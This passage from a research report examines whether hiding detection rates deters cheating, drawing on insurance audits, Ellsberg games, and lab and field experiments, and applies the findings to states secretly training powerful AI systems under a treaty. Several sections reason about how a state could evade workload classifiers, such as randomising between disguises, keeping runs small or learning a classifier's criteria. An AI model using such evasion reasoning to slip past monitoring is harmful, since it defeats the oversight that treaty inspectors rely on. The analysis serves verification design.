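The best-known rule for such choices comes from Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989). *Contracting in the Presence of Uncertainty* (Lang 2012) explains that a person following this rule has a set of probabilities she considers possible and judges each action by its lowest expected payoff across that set. With the usual payoffs, compliance brings 0 at any detection rate p, and cheating brings 2 − 3p, which is lowest when p is highest. An inspectee that follows the rule therefore cheats only if the highest rate it considers possible is below 2/3.

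Few decision makers are likely to be this gloomy. A more flexible rule puts a weight w on the worst case and 1 − w on the best. The payoff from cheating is then

2 − 3 × [w × highest rate + (1 − w) × lowest rate].

With w = 1 this is the worst-case rule. With w = 1/2 the inspectee acts on the midpoint of the range, and with w = 0 it simply hopes for the best. Cheating does not pay if

w > (deterrence threshold − lowest rate) / (highest rate − lowest rate).

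Suppose the true detection rate is 0.6. If the inspector publishes it, cheating has a payoff of 0.2 and every inspectee cheats. If the inspector keeps it secret and inspectees believe only that it lies between 0.4 and 0.8, cheating has a payoff of 0.8 at best and −0.4 at worst. An inspectee with w = 0.8 acts as if the rate were 0.72 and complies, while one with w = 0.6 acts as if it were 0.64 and cheats. The cutoff between cheating and complying is w = 2/3.

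If the true rate is 0.7, publishing it deters everyone, because the expected payoff from cheating is −0.1. If inspectees instead believe that the rate lies between 0.5 and 0.9, those with w below about 0.42 cheat. For example, an inspectee with w = 0.3 acts as if the rate were 0.62.

| True rate | Effect of publishing it | Believed range if it is secret | Weight on the worst case above which an inspectee complies |
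|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Deters nobody | 0.55 to 0.65 | No weight is enough |
| 0.6 | Deters nobody | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.67 |
| 0.6 | Deters nobody | 0.2 to 1 | 0.58 |
| 0.7 | Deters everyone | 0.65 to 0.75 | 0.17 |
| 0.7 | Deters everyone | 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.42 |
| 0.7 | Deters everyone | 0.4 to 1 | 0.44 |

All these ranges are centred on the true rate, so the required weight is 1/2 + (threshold − true rate) / width of the range. If the detector is too weak, the required weight is always above 1/2, so secrecy deters only inspectees that lean towards the worst case. It deters more of them as the range widens, and nobody if the range does not reach 2/3. If the detector is good enough, the required weight is always below 1/2, so the only inspectees that secrecy fails to deter are optimists. It fails to deter more inspectees if they underrate the detector. For example, if the true rate is 0.7 and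 they believe it lies between 0.3 and 0.9, the required weight rises to 0.61, and secrecy also fails to deter some inspectees that are mildly averse to ambiguity.

The choice of rule matters even more when a violation has to pass many checks. In section 2, a classifier checked a disguised training run 20 times, and the inspectee thought the classifier's chance of catching the run was either zero or 0.2 per check. An inspectee that averages the two cases expects to gain 0.52 from cheating, while one that fears the worst case puts its chance of being caught at 99 per cent and complies. An inspectee between these extremes complies if it puts a weight of at least about 0.67 on the worst case, the same as in the first example. But if the inspector could prove a detection rate of 0.1 per check, it would deter inspectees whatever weight they put on the worst case.

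### Why an insurer might hide its audit rate

Insurance companies check only some claims, and they rarely publish how many. This is puzzling, because the theory of inspector leadership implies that they should announce and commit to a high audit rate. Lang and Wambach (2008), in *The fog of fraud*, attribute the secrecy to ambiguity aversion. Lang's thesis contains a fuller version of the model, also written with Wambach.

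A customer pays a premium for cover against a loss. Only the customer knows whether the loss has happened, so a customer without a loss can still file a claim. An audit always reveals whether a claim is false. We set the cover at 2 and the fine for a false claim at 1, and ignore the risk aversion in the original model. As in the running example, an undetected false claim then brings 2 and a detected one costs 1, so an audit rate of 2/3 is enough to deter fraud.

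Lang and Wambach first hold the audit rate fixed and show that ambiguity-averse customers commit less fraud if they don't know the rate than if they do, provided their average guess is correct. The thesis proves this with a rule by Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005). Under this rule, a customer gives each possible audit rate a probability and works out her expected payoff at each one, as an averaging cheater does. But she adjusts the payoffs before averaging them, so that bad ones count for more. If she thinks the rate is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.8, a false claim brings her 0.8 or −0.4, which averages 0.2 without the adjustment. If she counts losses more than twice as heavily as gains, she stays honest.

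A fixed audit rate leaves out the insurer's own decision, and customers who understood that decision could work out the rate for themselves. The full model therefore needs something that they cannot work out, and Lang and Wambach choose the cost of an audit. Events take place in this order:

1. Insurers offer contracts and customers choose among them.
2. Each insurer learns whether its audits are cheap or expensive. It may now commit itself to an audit rate, at no cost.
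3. Some customers suffer a loss, and customers decide whether to file a claim.
4. An insurer that has made no commitment decides how many claims to audit.

Customers know the two possible costs and can predict what each type of insurer would do. They do not know which type their insurer is, or how likely each type is. Insurers know how ambiguity aversion varies among customers, but cannot observe it in any one customer.

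Suppose that 40 per cent of customers suffer a loss, that an audit costs either 0.4 or 1.7, and that the insurer keeps the fines. An insurer that commits to an audit rate announces 2/3, and nobody files a false claim. For every 100 customers, it receives 40 claims and audits about 27 of them. The audits cost 0.11 per customer if they are cheap and 0.45 if they are expensive.

Now suppose that neither type makes a commitment and that a third of the customers without a loss file false claims. For every 100 customers, an insurer receives 60 claims, of which 20 are false. Exposing a false claim is worth 3, because the insurer saves the cover and collects the fine, so an audit brings in 1 on average. The insurer with cheap audits therefore checks every claim, and the one with expensive audits checks none. The chance that a false claim is caught equals the chance that the insurer has cheap audits.

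In the 2008 version, a customer who is neutral towards ambiguity puts this chance at one half, because she has no reason to think either type more likely. An ambiguity-averse customer acts as if the chance were (1 + A)/2, where A runs from 0 to 1 and measures both her doubt and her dislike of it. She stays honest if (1 + A)/2 is above 2/3, that is, if A is above 1/3. If A is spread evenly among customers, a third of those without a loss file false claims, as we assumed.

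| | Cost per customer with a commitment | Cost per customer without one |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer with cheap audits | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Insurer with expensive audits | 0.45 | 0.40 |

These are the costs of audits and fraud, after fines. Both types of insurer do better without a commitment, for opposite reasons. The insurer with cheap audits spends 24 on auditing 60 claims but collects 20 in fines from people who hoped that its audits were expensive. The other insurer pays out 40 on false claims but saves the cost of audits, and it suffers less fraud than it otherwise would because many customers fear that its audits are cheap. Since neither type makes a commitment, customers can't use the lack of one to tell which type they face.

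The result depends on ambiguity aversion. If all customers were neutral to ambiguity, fraud would rise until 87 per cent of the customers without a loss filed claims, the point at which even expensive audits are just worth their cost. The insurer with expensive audits would then lose 1.05 per customer and prefer to commit to an audit rate. Lang points out that ordinary risk aversion has a different effect, because it makes fraud easier to deter whether or not the insurer announces its audit rate. The two audit costs also have to be far apart. If an expensive audit cost 1.4 instead of 1.7, a commitment would cost that insurer 0.37, less than the 0.40 it loses to fraud without one.

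A competitor would not win honest customers by publishing its audit rate, because customers pay for deterrence through their premiums. In the example, valid claims cost 0.80 per customer. If half of all insurers have cheap audits, an insurer that plans to commit to a published audit rate must charge 1.08 to break even, and one that does not must charge 1.02. Honest customers will not pay the extra 0.06 for the same cover to learn the audit rate.

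Lang also shows that a competitor cannot attract only the honest customers. Everyone who intends to be honest values a contract the same way, so they all move or all stay. If they all moved, 60 per cent of the claims at the old insurers would be false, and even expensive audits would be worthwhile there. The dishonest customers would expect this and move too. A law that forced insurers to commit would leave customers worse off in this example, with a premium of 1.08 instead of 1.02. If insurers already know their costs when they offer contracts, silence can still be an equilibrium, but only under further conditions, including one on how common losses are.

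The evidence for this explanation is indirect. Lang reports that insurers publish no data on audits and block access to them. An insurance executive told him and Wambach that publishing the figures might encourage more customers to try fraud. The US tax authority has defended the secrecy of its audit procedures in court, and has described "the uncertainty in the minds of the taxpayers" as one of its tools. In the published version of *The fog of fraud*, Lang and Wambach (2013) also consider their finding relevant to taxes. But an insurer might equally stay silent because nobody would believe its announcement, or because it wants to protect its methods. It is also unclear whether insurers' practices are the best available. Lang cites an estimate by Dionne and colleagues (2009) that the companies in their sample could save up to 41 per cent of the cost of fraud with a better audit strategy.

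The argument against commitment applies poorly to a treaty, because an inspectorate does not profit from the violations it finds. If the insurers in the example had to pass the fines on to the state, the one with cheap audits would spend 0.24 per customer without a commitment and 0.11 with one, so it would commit. Customers would then conclude that any insurer that stayed silent had expensive audits and checked nothing. That insurer would face fraud from everyone, so it would commit too. A treaty inspector is even worse off, because in section 1 it loses 2 even when it detects a violation. Lang and Wambach's first result does apply to a treaty, because it concerns only the inspectee. An inspector stuck with a detection rate slightly below the threshold can deter some ambiguity-averse inspectees by not revealing the rate.

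### An inspector that does not know its own rate

Insurers in this model know how often they audit. *Ellsberg Games and the Strategic Use of Ambiguity* (Sass, 2013), a thesis that builds on joint work with Frank Riedel, studies players who deliberately avoid knowing their own odds. In ordinary game theory, a player can conceal a choice by leaving it to a die or a roulette wheel, and the opponent may know the odds. Sass also lets players use an Ellsberg urn, such as one with 100 red and blue balls, 30 to 50 of them red. She suggests imagining that an independent laboratory fills the urn, so that the player who draws from it knows no more about the odds than the opponent. The players evaluate each other's urns by the worst case.

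One of her examples is a tax authority that deliberately selects people for inspection by a procedure so complicated that nobody, including the authority itself, can put a probability on being chosen. This protects its staff from bribery. The same precaution could make sense for an international inspectorate, because its officials cannot leak a rate they do not know.

Sass shows that the equilibria of ordinary game theory remain when players may use urns, and that new ones can appear. In a three-player peace negotiation, the ordinary equilibrium leads to war, but another equilibrium, with an urn, leads to peace. In two-player zero-sum games, where the players have directly opposed interests, urns don't change the value of the game, the payoff that each side can secure.

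An inspection game has two players but is not zero-sum, so we can apply her definitions to the payoffs in section 1. If both sides choose at the same time, the inspector normally has to check with probability 2/3, and the inspectee cheats a quarter of the time. With an urn, the inspector can leave the probability of a check anywhere between, say, 0.4 and 2/3. A worst-case inspectee looks only at the upper end, so it is still indifferent between cheating and complying. If it still cheats a quarter of the time, the inspector's payoff is −1.25 with or without a check, so neither side has a reason to change. The urn may reduce inspections, but it doesn't reduce cheating or benefit the inspector.

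Uncertainty about the detection rate is more useful to an inspector that can make a binding announcement. Suppose the inspector announces that a laboratory has set the inspection rate between 0.4 and 0.7. An inspectee that assumes the worst expects −0.1 from cheating and complies, although the actual rate may be only 0.4. The announcement is a public promise that others can verify later, when the laboratory opens the urn, whereas an inspector that hides its rate altogether makes no such promise. But this range deters only inspectees that put a weight above 0.89 on the worst case, while an announced rate of 0.7 would deter every inspectee.

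Sass also finds that players often have a strategy that gives them the same payoff whatever the opponent's urn contains, and she calls this immunization. For an inspectee this strategy is compliance, which always gives a payoff of 0. Ambiguity aversion helps the inspector only because the inspectee has a safe alternative to cheating.

### Whether states are cautious and stay in doubt

Compliance may not seem safe to a state that suspects a rival of secretly training a powerful AI system. If the suspicion is right, complying gives the state its worst-case payoff of −1, whereas a secret programme of its own would let it keep up. If it believes that the detection rate lies between 0.4 and 0.8, its worst-case payoff from cheating is −0.4, so a state that fears the worst will cheat. An inspectorate that reassures each state about its rivals may therefore deter cheating better than one that keeps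 them all uncertain about detection.

There is some evidence that organisations avoid ambiguity. Lang cites studies by Kunreuther and colleagues (1995) and Cabantous (2007) in which insurers asked for higher premiums, and turned down more risks, when they did not know the probabilities. It is much less certain that governments do the same when they consider breaking a treaty. Experiments mostly test individuals who bet small sums, while a government has advisers who can argue over a range of estimates until they settle on a single number. A leader who wants the forbidden system may also choose advisers who put the detection rate at 0.4.

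The number of inspectees matters too. An insurer benefits if most of its customers are cautious, but a treaty may fail because of one incautious state. If each of ten states independently has an 80 per cent chance of being cautious enough for secrecy to deter it, the chance that secrecy deters all ten is only about 11 per cent.

People may also be wary of betting on Ellsberg's urn for a reason that does not apply to inspections. In *Benevolent and Malevolent Ellsberg Games*, Dominiak and Duersch (2015) treat the experiment as a game in which a second player decides how many balls of each colour to put in the urn. Anyone who suspects that this player wants them to lose has good reason to avoid the bet. An inspector also wants the cheater to fail, but it can't choose its detection rate freely, because the rate depends on its instruments and staff. If the rate were high, the inspector would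 be glad to let the cheater know.

With the usual payoffs, an inspector whose detection rate is above 2/3 can deter everyone by publishing it. If all such inspectors do so, an inspectee facing a silent inspector can conclude that the rate is at most 2/3. The range of possible rates then shrinks from 0.4–0.8 to 0.4–0.67, and even an inspectee that considers only the worst case expects no loss from cheating. This problem doesn't arise in Lang and Wambach's equilibrium because both types of insurer benefit from silence. A treaty inspector would need a reason for silence that also applied to strong detectors, such as the concern that publishing the rate might help an informed evader.

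Inspectees can also narrow the range themselves. Lang and Wambach note that if customers knew the cost of an audit, they could calculate how often insurers audit. Similarly, a state with its own AI industry can build workload classifiers, test them on its own data centres and estimate how well any classifier of that kind is likely to work. The state then remains uncertain only about what it cannot reproduce, such as the quality of the inspector's data.

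An inspectee may be able to remove the ambiguity by tossing a coin, without learning anything about the detection rate. Howard Raiffa raised this objection to Ellsberg's experiments in 1961. A player who faces the urn with the unknown mixture can toss a coin to decide which colour to bet on, and the chance of winning is then one half whatever the urn contains. Suppose, similarly, that a state has two ways to disguise a training run. It knows that the classifier catches one of them 80 per cent of the time and the other 40 per cent, but not which is which. If it considers only the worst case, it rejects both, because either might have the 80 per cent rate. If it tosses a coin to choose between them, its chance of being caught is 60 per cent whichever one has the higher rate, and it expects to gain 0.2 from cheating.

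*Ambiguous Contracts* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion about a principal who deliberately leaves an agent's contract ambiguous. The principal can exploit the agent's ambiguity aversion only if the agent cannot randomise. Not everyone accepts that a coin toss helps, because once the coin has landed, the state again faces a single disguise that the classifier may catch 80 per cent of the time, and it will back out if it reconsiders. The state can avoid this by giving a subordinate the coin and the order to proceed. The coin also works only if the classifier is weak against one disguise when it is strong against the other. If the classifier is either good at catching both or bad at catching both, the state remains in doubt about its chance of being caught.

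### The cheater that demands near-certain concealment

A state may also be cautious because it has so much to lose from exposure, whatever it thinks about ambiguity. This argument is familiar from the debate about verifying a nuclear test ban. Monitors often describe their capability by the smallest explosion that they would detect with 90 per cent probability. A government that secretly tested at that size would be caught nine times out of ten. To have a 90 per cent chance of escaping detection, it would have to keep to smaller explosions that the monitors would detect only 10 per cent of the time.

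The same applies to a classifier that detects large training runs more easily than small ones. Suppose it catches a run of size s with probability s⁴ / (s⁴ + 57.7⁴). This curve is invented, and its detection rate at size 100 is 90 per cent. A state with the usual payoffs accepts a detection rate of up to 2/3, so it can train runs up to size 69. A state that accepts a rate of only 10 per cent must stop at size 33, a third of the size at which the inspector claims to be reliable.

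The formula in section 1 already allows for this. It gives a threshold of 10 per cent when the loss is nine times the gain, so a state that gained 2 from a successful violation would have to lose 18 from a punished one. Such a state might depend on the treaty for its own security, or have a government that would not survive the scandal. As Bebchuk and Kaplow's argument implies, deterrence at such low rates is sensitive to small errors in the state's estimate of the rate.

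If the state does not know how sensitive the classifier is, caution may reduce the size of its run further. Suppose it believes that the size at which the classifier catches 90 per cent of runs lies anywhere between 50 and 200, when the true value is 100. A state that considers only the worst case, and still accepts no more than a 10 per cent risk, can go no higher than 17. One that considers only the best case goes up to 67, twice the size it would have chosen if the inspector had published the curve. The state still cheats in both cases, but uncertainty changes the size of the run, which may be enough for a treaty concerned mainly with the largest ones.

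The argument's weakness is its assumption about how much risk a cheater will accept. A state that believes a rival is about to overtake it may settle for even odds of escaping detection. On the curve above, if a treaty body assumed that every cheater would want a 90 per cent chance of escaping, it would expect no secret runs larger than 33, but a state with the usual payoffs could profit from runs up to twice that size.

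## Experiments and field studies with hidden detection rates

If some people give more weight to the worst case and others to the best, Section 3 implies that hiding a detection rate too low to deter should stop some people from cheating, while hiding one high enough to deter should tempt some people who would otherwise comply. Economists and criminologists have looked for this pattern among students, drivers, taxpayers and offenders, and most of their results fit it. But few of the studies changed only what people knew about the detection rate, and none involved a government deciding whether to break a rule.

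### An officer who can show or hide

The experiment closest to an inspection game is in Calford and DeAngelo's *Ambiguity and enforcement* (2022). They recruited 182 undergraduates at Purdue University and paired them at random in each round, one as a police officer and one as a driver. The instructions called them a supervisor and a worker, so that the students' feelings about the law would not affect their choices. The driver could speed on road A, speed on road B or obey the limit. Obeying gave a 50 per cent chance of winning 100 points. Speeding gave a 90 per cent chance minus the officer's monitoring rate on that road, so it gave better odds than obeying only if that rate was below 40 per cent.

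The officer paid for monitoring and decided how to divide it between the two roads. The driver always saw the total. In some rounds the experimenters decided whether the driver also saw the division, and in others the officer decided. A driver who saw only a total of 80 per cent knew that the monitoring rate averaged 40 per cent across the roads, but not the rate on either one.

The experiment includes a second road because, with only one, the driver would conclude that a hidden rate must be too low to deter, as with the silent treaty inspector in section 3. Keeping the total public avoids this problem, so the experiment tests something between a secret draw and a fully hidden rate.

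Calford and DeAngelo ran one version with 110 students, in which drivers played for the lottery described above, and another with 72 students, in which drivers received the lottery's average value for certain. The first version isolates the reaction to unknown odds, while the second adds the ordinary dislike of risk. The researchers fitted a curve to each set of choices, and we can calculate from their coefficients how often drivers obeyed. The table gives the rate on the less monitored road where drivers saw the division, and the average of the two roads where they did not.

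| Monitoring rate | Lottery, division shown | Lottery, division hidden | Certain payment, division shown | Certain payment, division hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | 13% | 0% | 11% |
| 30% | 6% | 22% | 0% | 25% |
| 40% | 34% | 33% | 47% | 46% |
| 50% | 80% | 48% | 100% | 68% |
| 60% | 97% | 62% | 100% | 85% |

Hiding the division helped when monitoring was too weak to deter and hurt when it was strong enough. The shown and hidden curves cross almost exactly at the break-even rate of 40 per cent. The difference in their steepness is more than five times its standard error in the lottery version and more than three times in the other, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The result also suggests that "low" and "high" detection rates should mean rates below and above the deterrence threshold. With the payoffs in our running example, the curves would cross at 2/3.

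Calford and DeAngelo inferred the students' attitudes to ambiguity from the gap between the shown and hidden rounds. They did not use a separate test, such as a choice between Ellsberg's urns, because earlier studies had found that people who avoid unknown odds in one setting often do not in another, and that a second task can affect behaviour in the first. Without a separate test, the experiment can't show whether the students who disliked ambiguity were the ones who obeyed.

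Calford and DeAngelo offer two explanations of the crossing. Each student may avoid unknown odds when speeding looks attractive and seek them out when it looks like a bad bet, as prospect theory, a psychological account of choice, suggests for gains and losses. Or the students may differ in how cautious or optimistic they are. Nearly everybody speeds at a known rate of 30 per cent, so hiding the rate can change the behaviour only of the cautious. At a known rate of 50 per cent most people obey, so hiding it can change mainly the behaviour of the optimists. Section 3 assumes the second explanation.

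A third possibility is that people choose more erratically when they know less. If so, the two curves should cross where half the drivers obey. In the lottery version they cross where a third do, which counts against this explanation, but in the other version they cross where about half do.

An officer whose job was to prevent speeding started with 80 points, lost 40 if the driver sped and lost 20 for each full unit of monitoring. In the version with certain payments, we estimate that such an officer did best by monitoring each road at 45 per cent and showing drivers the division. About 99 per cent of drivers would then obey, and the officer would earn 61 points on average. An officer who hid the division would do best with an average of 63 per cent per road, but only 88 per cent of drivers would obey and the officer would earn 50 points. Secrecy helps only an officer limited to weak monitoring.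 At 30 per cent per road, hiding the division raises the officer's payoff from 28 to 38 points.

The students who played officers seem to have understood this, at least roughly. When they could choose whether to reveal the division, those whose job was to prevent speeding did so in 74 per cent of rounds. Those who earned more when they caught speeding drivers did so in 64 to 67 per cent.

### Vague fines

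An inspector can also be vague about the penalty. *The Framing of Information and Effective Enforcement Mechanisms* (2020) reports an experiment with 424 students at the University of California, San Diego. Each student saw five cards, numbered 1 to 5, and chose what number to report for each. The computer then picked one card and paid $2 times the reported number. In four of the five groups, it also checked the report with a probability of 20 per cent, which everyone knew, and fined those who had lied. One group knew that the fine was $5. Another knew that it was $3 or $7 with equal odds. The other two faced the same odds, but one learned only that the fine was "at least $3" and the other only that it was "at most $7".

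A 20 per cent audit rate is far too low to deter a student who cares only about money. With card 3, honesty pays $6 and a successful lie pays $10. A student who is caught pays a $5 fine and keeps $5, only $1 less than honesty pays, so the deterrence threshold is an audit rate of 80 per cent. The experiment therefore tests ambiguity only below the threshold.

The table gives the change in the share of students who lied, in percentage points, compared with the group that knew the fine was $5. Standard errors are in brackets.

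| What students learned about the fine | Card 2 | Card 3 |
|---|---|---|
| $3 or $7, with equal odds | −2 (6) | −12 (7) |
| At most $7 | −8 (6) | −14 (7) |
| At least $3 | −21 (6) | −31 (7) |

The paper concludes that vague fines deter better than exact ones, but its evidence is strong only for "at least $3". Students who knew that the fine was at most $7 lied about as often as those who knew the exact odds, and the difference for card 3 is well within chance (p = 0.82). Unlike "at most $7", "at least $3" leaves people to imagine the worst case. The threat of any fine cut the share of students who lied on every card from 64 per cent to about a third or less, but that share did not differ significantly between vague and exact fines.

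Fear of the worst fine cannot fully explain why some students told the truth. Students knew that the experimenters could take back no more than the $10 a student might earn. Even a student who assumed a $10 fine would earn $8 on average by lying with card 3, compared with $6 for honesty. Those who told the truth must also have disliked risk or felt uncomfortable about lying.

A follow-up with 190 other students tried to measure attitudes to ambiguity directly. After making their choices, the students estimated, in random order, the average fine that earlier participants had paid and the fine they would pay themselves. The paper classed the roughly half who expected to pay more than the average as ambiguity-averse. They were 17 percentage points less likely than the others to lie with card 2 (standard error 6) and with card 3 (standard error 7). Students' choices varied with the fine they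 expected to pay themselves, but little with their estimate of other people's fines.

This measure predicts behaviour but is a weak test of ambiguity aversion. Expecting worse luck than other people could just be pessimism, and the students earned nothing for an accurate answer to the second question. They expected to pay $5.04 on average, almost exactly the true average, so vagueness did not work by making students in general overestimate the fine.

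### Tax experiments

Researchers have hidden the detection rate itself in laboratory tax experiments since the 1980s. Snow and Warren (2005), in *Ambiguity About Audit Probability, Tax Compliance, and Taxpayer Welfare*, summarise several of these experiments. Spicer and Thomas (1982) found that people evaded less when audits were more likely, but that this effect weakened as information about the audit probability became less precise. Alm, Jackson and McKee (1992) found that uncertainty about the audit rate increased compliance when taxpayers believed that their own evasion would not affect government spending. This condition matters for a treaty, whose members benefit from one another's compliance, because a violation by a large state could change what all of them get.

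Casey and Scholz (1991) compared a low audit rate with a high one. Barnum and Nagin (2021) report in *Ambiguity and legal compliance* that vague information about the risk reduced tax cheating when the probability of detection was around 10 per cent and increased it when the probability was around 90 per cent. Casey and Scholz called these boundary effects. When the expected rate is near zero, the true rate has more room to be higher than lower, and when it is near 100 per cent, the true rate has more room to be lower.

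Salmon and Shniderman (2019), in *Ambiguity in criminal punishment*, changed the audit rate during their experiment. They suggested that field studies of punishment may give mixed results because people rarely know the probability of being punished. According to *The Framing of Information and Effective Enforcement Mechanisms*, their participants responded to changes in a known probability much as standard theory predicts, but hardly responded when the probability was ambiguous. This agrees with Spicer and Thomas, and with the Purdue experiment. In the lottery version of the Purdue experiment, raising the monitoring rate from 30 to 50 per cent raised compliance from 6 to 80 per cent when drivers could see the rate, but only from 22 to 48 per cent when they could not. An inspectorate that secretly improves its detector may therefore gain little extra deterrence.

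Some of the uncertainty in these experiments has known odds, which makes it risk rather than ambiguity. Calford and DeAngelo mention an earlier study by DeAngelo and Charness (2012), in which people broke a rule less often when they did not know which enforcement regime they would face, although the expected cost was the same. Because they knew the odds of each regime, the result suggests that people dislike risk. The averaging cheater of section 2 would not have changed their behavior.

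### Drivers and offenders

Outside the laboratory, researchers usually have to ask people how sure they are of the risk. Barnum and Nagin showed 1,147 experienced American drivers three videos of a car speeding on an interstate highway, and varied the circumstances at random. The drivers estimated the chance of a ticket, stated how sure they were of the estimate, and said whether they would speed themselves. Barnum and Nagin measured ambiguity by how unsure the drivers were. Less sure drivers were generally less willing to speed, but this effect was weaker when they thought a ticket likely than when they thought it unlikely.

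Their explanation does not require people to dislike ambiguity. Each driver has a maximum acceptable risk of being caught, say 30 per cent, and a range of estimates of that risk instead of a single one. Suppose a driver thinks the risk is about 20 per cent. If the estimates run from 15 to 25 per cent, all of them are acceptable and the driver speeds. If they run evenly from 0 to 40 per cent, a quarter of them are above 30 per cent and deter the driver. Another driver thinks the risk is about 40 per cent. Estimates from 35 to 45 per cent always deter this driver, but if they run evenly from 20 to 60 per cent, a quarter of them are below 30 per cent and make speeding acceptable.

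This works only if a driver acts on whichever estimate comes to mind at the time. A driver who averaged the whole range would ignore its width, as in section 2.

The drivers only said what they would do. Barnum and Nagin varied the scene in the video, not how sure drivers were of their estimates, and people who are unsure may differ in other ways that also make them drive more slowly.

Loughran and colleagues (2011) found a similar reversal in data on serious adolescent offenders followed into early adulthood and in a survey that asked students hypothetical questions. More ambiguity about the chance of arrest was associated with more deterrence when offenders thought that chance was low, and less when they thought it was high. Barnum and Nagin point out that the offender data contained no direct measure of ambiguity and recorded perceived risk only over periods of 6 to 12 months, without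 details of particular opportunities for crime.

Pickett and colleagues (2016) found no statistically significant deterrent effect of ambiguity, although perceived certainty of arrest did deter. Barnum and Nagin reply that this study assumed ambiguity has the same effect at every level of risk. If ambiguity deters crime at low risk and encourages it at high risk, the two effects could cancel out in an average. Their reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because a null result counts against it only if the study separated low from high risks.

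In one field study, *The Impact of Ambiguity-induced Error in Offender Decision-making* (Midgette, Loughran and Tahamont, 2021), the rules themselves changed what offenders could expect. The participants had been arrested for drunk driving, had to take alcohol tests, and went briefly to jail if they broke the rules. Some were under a zero-tolerance rule, and others were under a relaxed version that left them less certain when drinking would lead to punishment. After 30 days, people under the relaxed rule were 27 to 28 percentage points more likely to have committed a violation than matched people under the zero-tolerance rule. This was an increase of 84 to 93 per cent, which implies that about 30 per cent of the strict group and almost 60 per cent of the relaxed group had broken the rules. A difference was still detectable after 180 days.

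The result is consistent with ambiguity weakening deterrence where punishment would otherwise be nearly certain. But the relaxed rule was also more lenient, so people may have drunk more because they correctly expected less punishment. Midgette and colleagues attribute the harm to laxity in the programme's design.

The evidence from police practice is even less controlled. In data on 1,606 American cities, Calford and DeAngelo found that police forces used fewer unmarked cars where the city relied more on revenue from fines. This could mean that cities in need of money want drivers to feel safe enough to speed, but the researchers warn that inferring causes from these data is extremely difficult. They also mention a Tennessee campaign in which police advertised almost 900 drink-driving checkpoints. Fatal drink-driving crashes fell by more than 20 per cent compared with places without checkpoints.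 Nobody ran the same checkpoints unannounced, so the comparison does not show what the advertising contributed. A trial in India found that drivers learn to avoid checkpoints in fixed places.

### What taxpayers believe about audits

Tax offices have the longest experience with deliberately vague detection rates, and they operate far below the threshold. Snow and Warren report that the US tax authority audited fewer than 0.6 per cent of individual returns in 2002. A taxpayer caught hiding $100 of tax had to pay between $120 and $175. Being caught therefore meant a loss of $20 to $75, compared with a gain of $100 for escaping detection, so the threshold was between 57 and 83 per cent. For most people, the true chance of detection is higher than the audit rate because employers and banks report many incomes directly. Even so, a taxpayer who could hide income and knew these numbers would have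 little reason to declare it.

Many taxpayers do not know the audit rate. Choo, Fonseca and Myles (2014) write that uneducated guesses about it are often wrong by a factor of ten. Alm and colleagues (1992) and Scholz and Pinney (1995), both cited by Snow and Warren, found that people tend to overestimate the chance of an audit. Secrecy then helps the tax office even if taxpayers average their estimates, as in section 2, because publishing a rate of 0.6 per cent would correct the error.

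The evidence on whether people also dislike the uncertainty itself depends on how researchers analyse their choices. According to Snow and Warren, studies that fit one curve to everybody's choices suggest that a typical person welcomes uncertainty about a small probability of loss, and would evade more if the audit rate were vague, while studies of individuals suggest the reverse. When the probability of a loss was 0.001, three quarters of the participants in an experiment by Einhorn and Hogarth (1986) were ambiguity-averse, 20 per cent were neutral and 5 per cent preferred ambiguity. Kivi and Shogren (2002) found that nearly two thirds were averse, 30 per cent were neutral and 9 per cent preferred ambiguity.

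Snow and Warren doubt that vagueness is a good policy even if most taxpayers dislike ambiguity. Vagueness has no effect on taxpayers who are neutral, and it encourages those who like ambiguity to evade more. If these few have a lot of income to hide, the tax office may lose more from them than it gains from everybody else.

### From students and taxpayers to states

The people in these studies had little at stake and few ways to learn the detection rate. The students at Purdue earned about $25 on average, and a lie in the card experiment could earn at most $8. By contrast, a state considering a secret training run can employ analysts, test classifiers on its own data centres and spend months on the decision.

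Secrecy about detection may deter people less when they have more to gain from cheating. Scholz and Pinney found that the more taxpayers could expect to gain from evasion, the less they overestimated the audit rate. People with more to hide may take more trouble to find out the rate, or wishful thinking may lower their estimates. Either would also keep a state with a strong motive to cheat from overestimating its risk of detection, the mistake that tax offices rely on. The study covered only individual taxpayers, so applying it to governments is a guess.

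Attitudes to ambiguity may not carry over either. Calford and DeAngelo cite papers by Kelsey and le Roux, published between 2015 and 2018, which found that a person's attitude in one setting often does little to predict their attitude in another. A government that pays extra to avoid unknown odds in a weapons purchase may not mind them when it considers breaking a treaty. Even among students, ambiguity aversion is less common than the popularity of Ellsberg's urns suggests. Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann (2015) found it in relatively few of the situations they tested.

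The position of the threshold is a more serious problem for applying the results to a treaty. Tax audits, speed traps and the card experiment all involve detection rates far too low to deter someone who calculates whether cheating is worthwhile, so there is little deterrence for secrecy to weaken. A workload classifier worth building would ideally catch more than two in three disguised training runs. There is much less evidence about rates that high, but the laboratory results at Purdue and those of Casey and Scholz suggest that hiding them weakens deterrence.

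As section 3 noted, secrecy may have to deter every member of a treaty, and the effects in these experiments are too small for that. In the Purdue experiment, hiding the division at ten points below the break-even rate persuaded about a quarter of the drivers to obey. Ten states that each complied with that probability would almost never all comply. At ten points above the break-even rate, 68 per cent of the drivers obeyed with the division hidden, whereas virtually all obeyed with certain payments and a visible division. Ten states that each complied with a probability of 68 per cent would all comply only about 2 per cent of the time. If 5 to 9 per cent of states preferred ambiguity, as in the experiments on small losses, a group of ten would have a 40 to 61 per cent chance of including at least one of them.

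Those who cheat despite a warning may also become harder to catch. In a study of financial auditing that involved Chez Sealy of the University of Alabama, researchers told some managers that their auditors would think strategically about how managers might evade them. According to the university's summary, *Auditors can prevent fraud just by tipping their hand*, these managers were less likely to commit fraud, although they didn't know what the auditors would do. But those who still committed fraud worked harder to hide it. The summary gives no figures, but if a warning reduced the number of frauds from 100 to 60 and the detection rate from 60 to 30 per cent, for example, the number of undetected frauds would rise from 40 to 42. A state has far more resources than a manager to hide its cheating, and a message that deters the hesitant states could leave the inspector facing only the best-prepared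 one.

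## Hiding what the classifier looks for

In sections 2 to 4, an inspectee's knowledge affected its willingness to cheat but not the detection rate. Knowledge of a classifier's criteria does lower the detection rate, because an inspectee that learns which signals the classifier uses and where the alarm threshold lies can plan its violation around them.

The hypothetical detector in section 1 caught 95 per cent of clumsy violations and 50 per cent of those by an informed evader, so it deters a state only while its criteria stay hidden.

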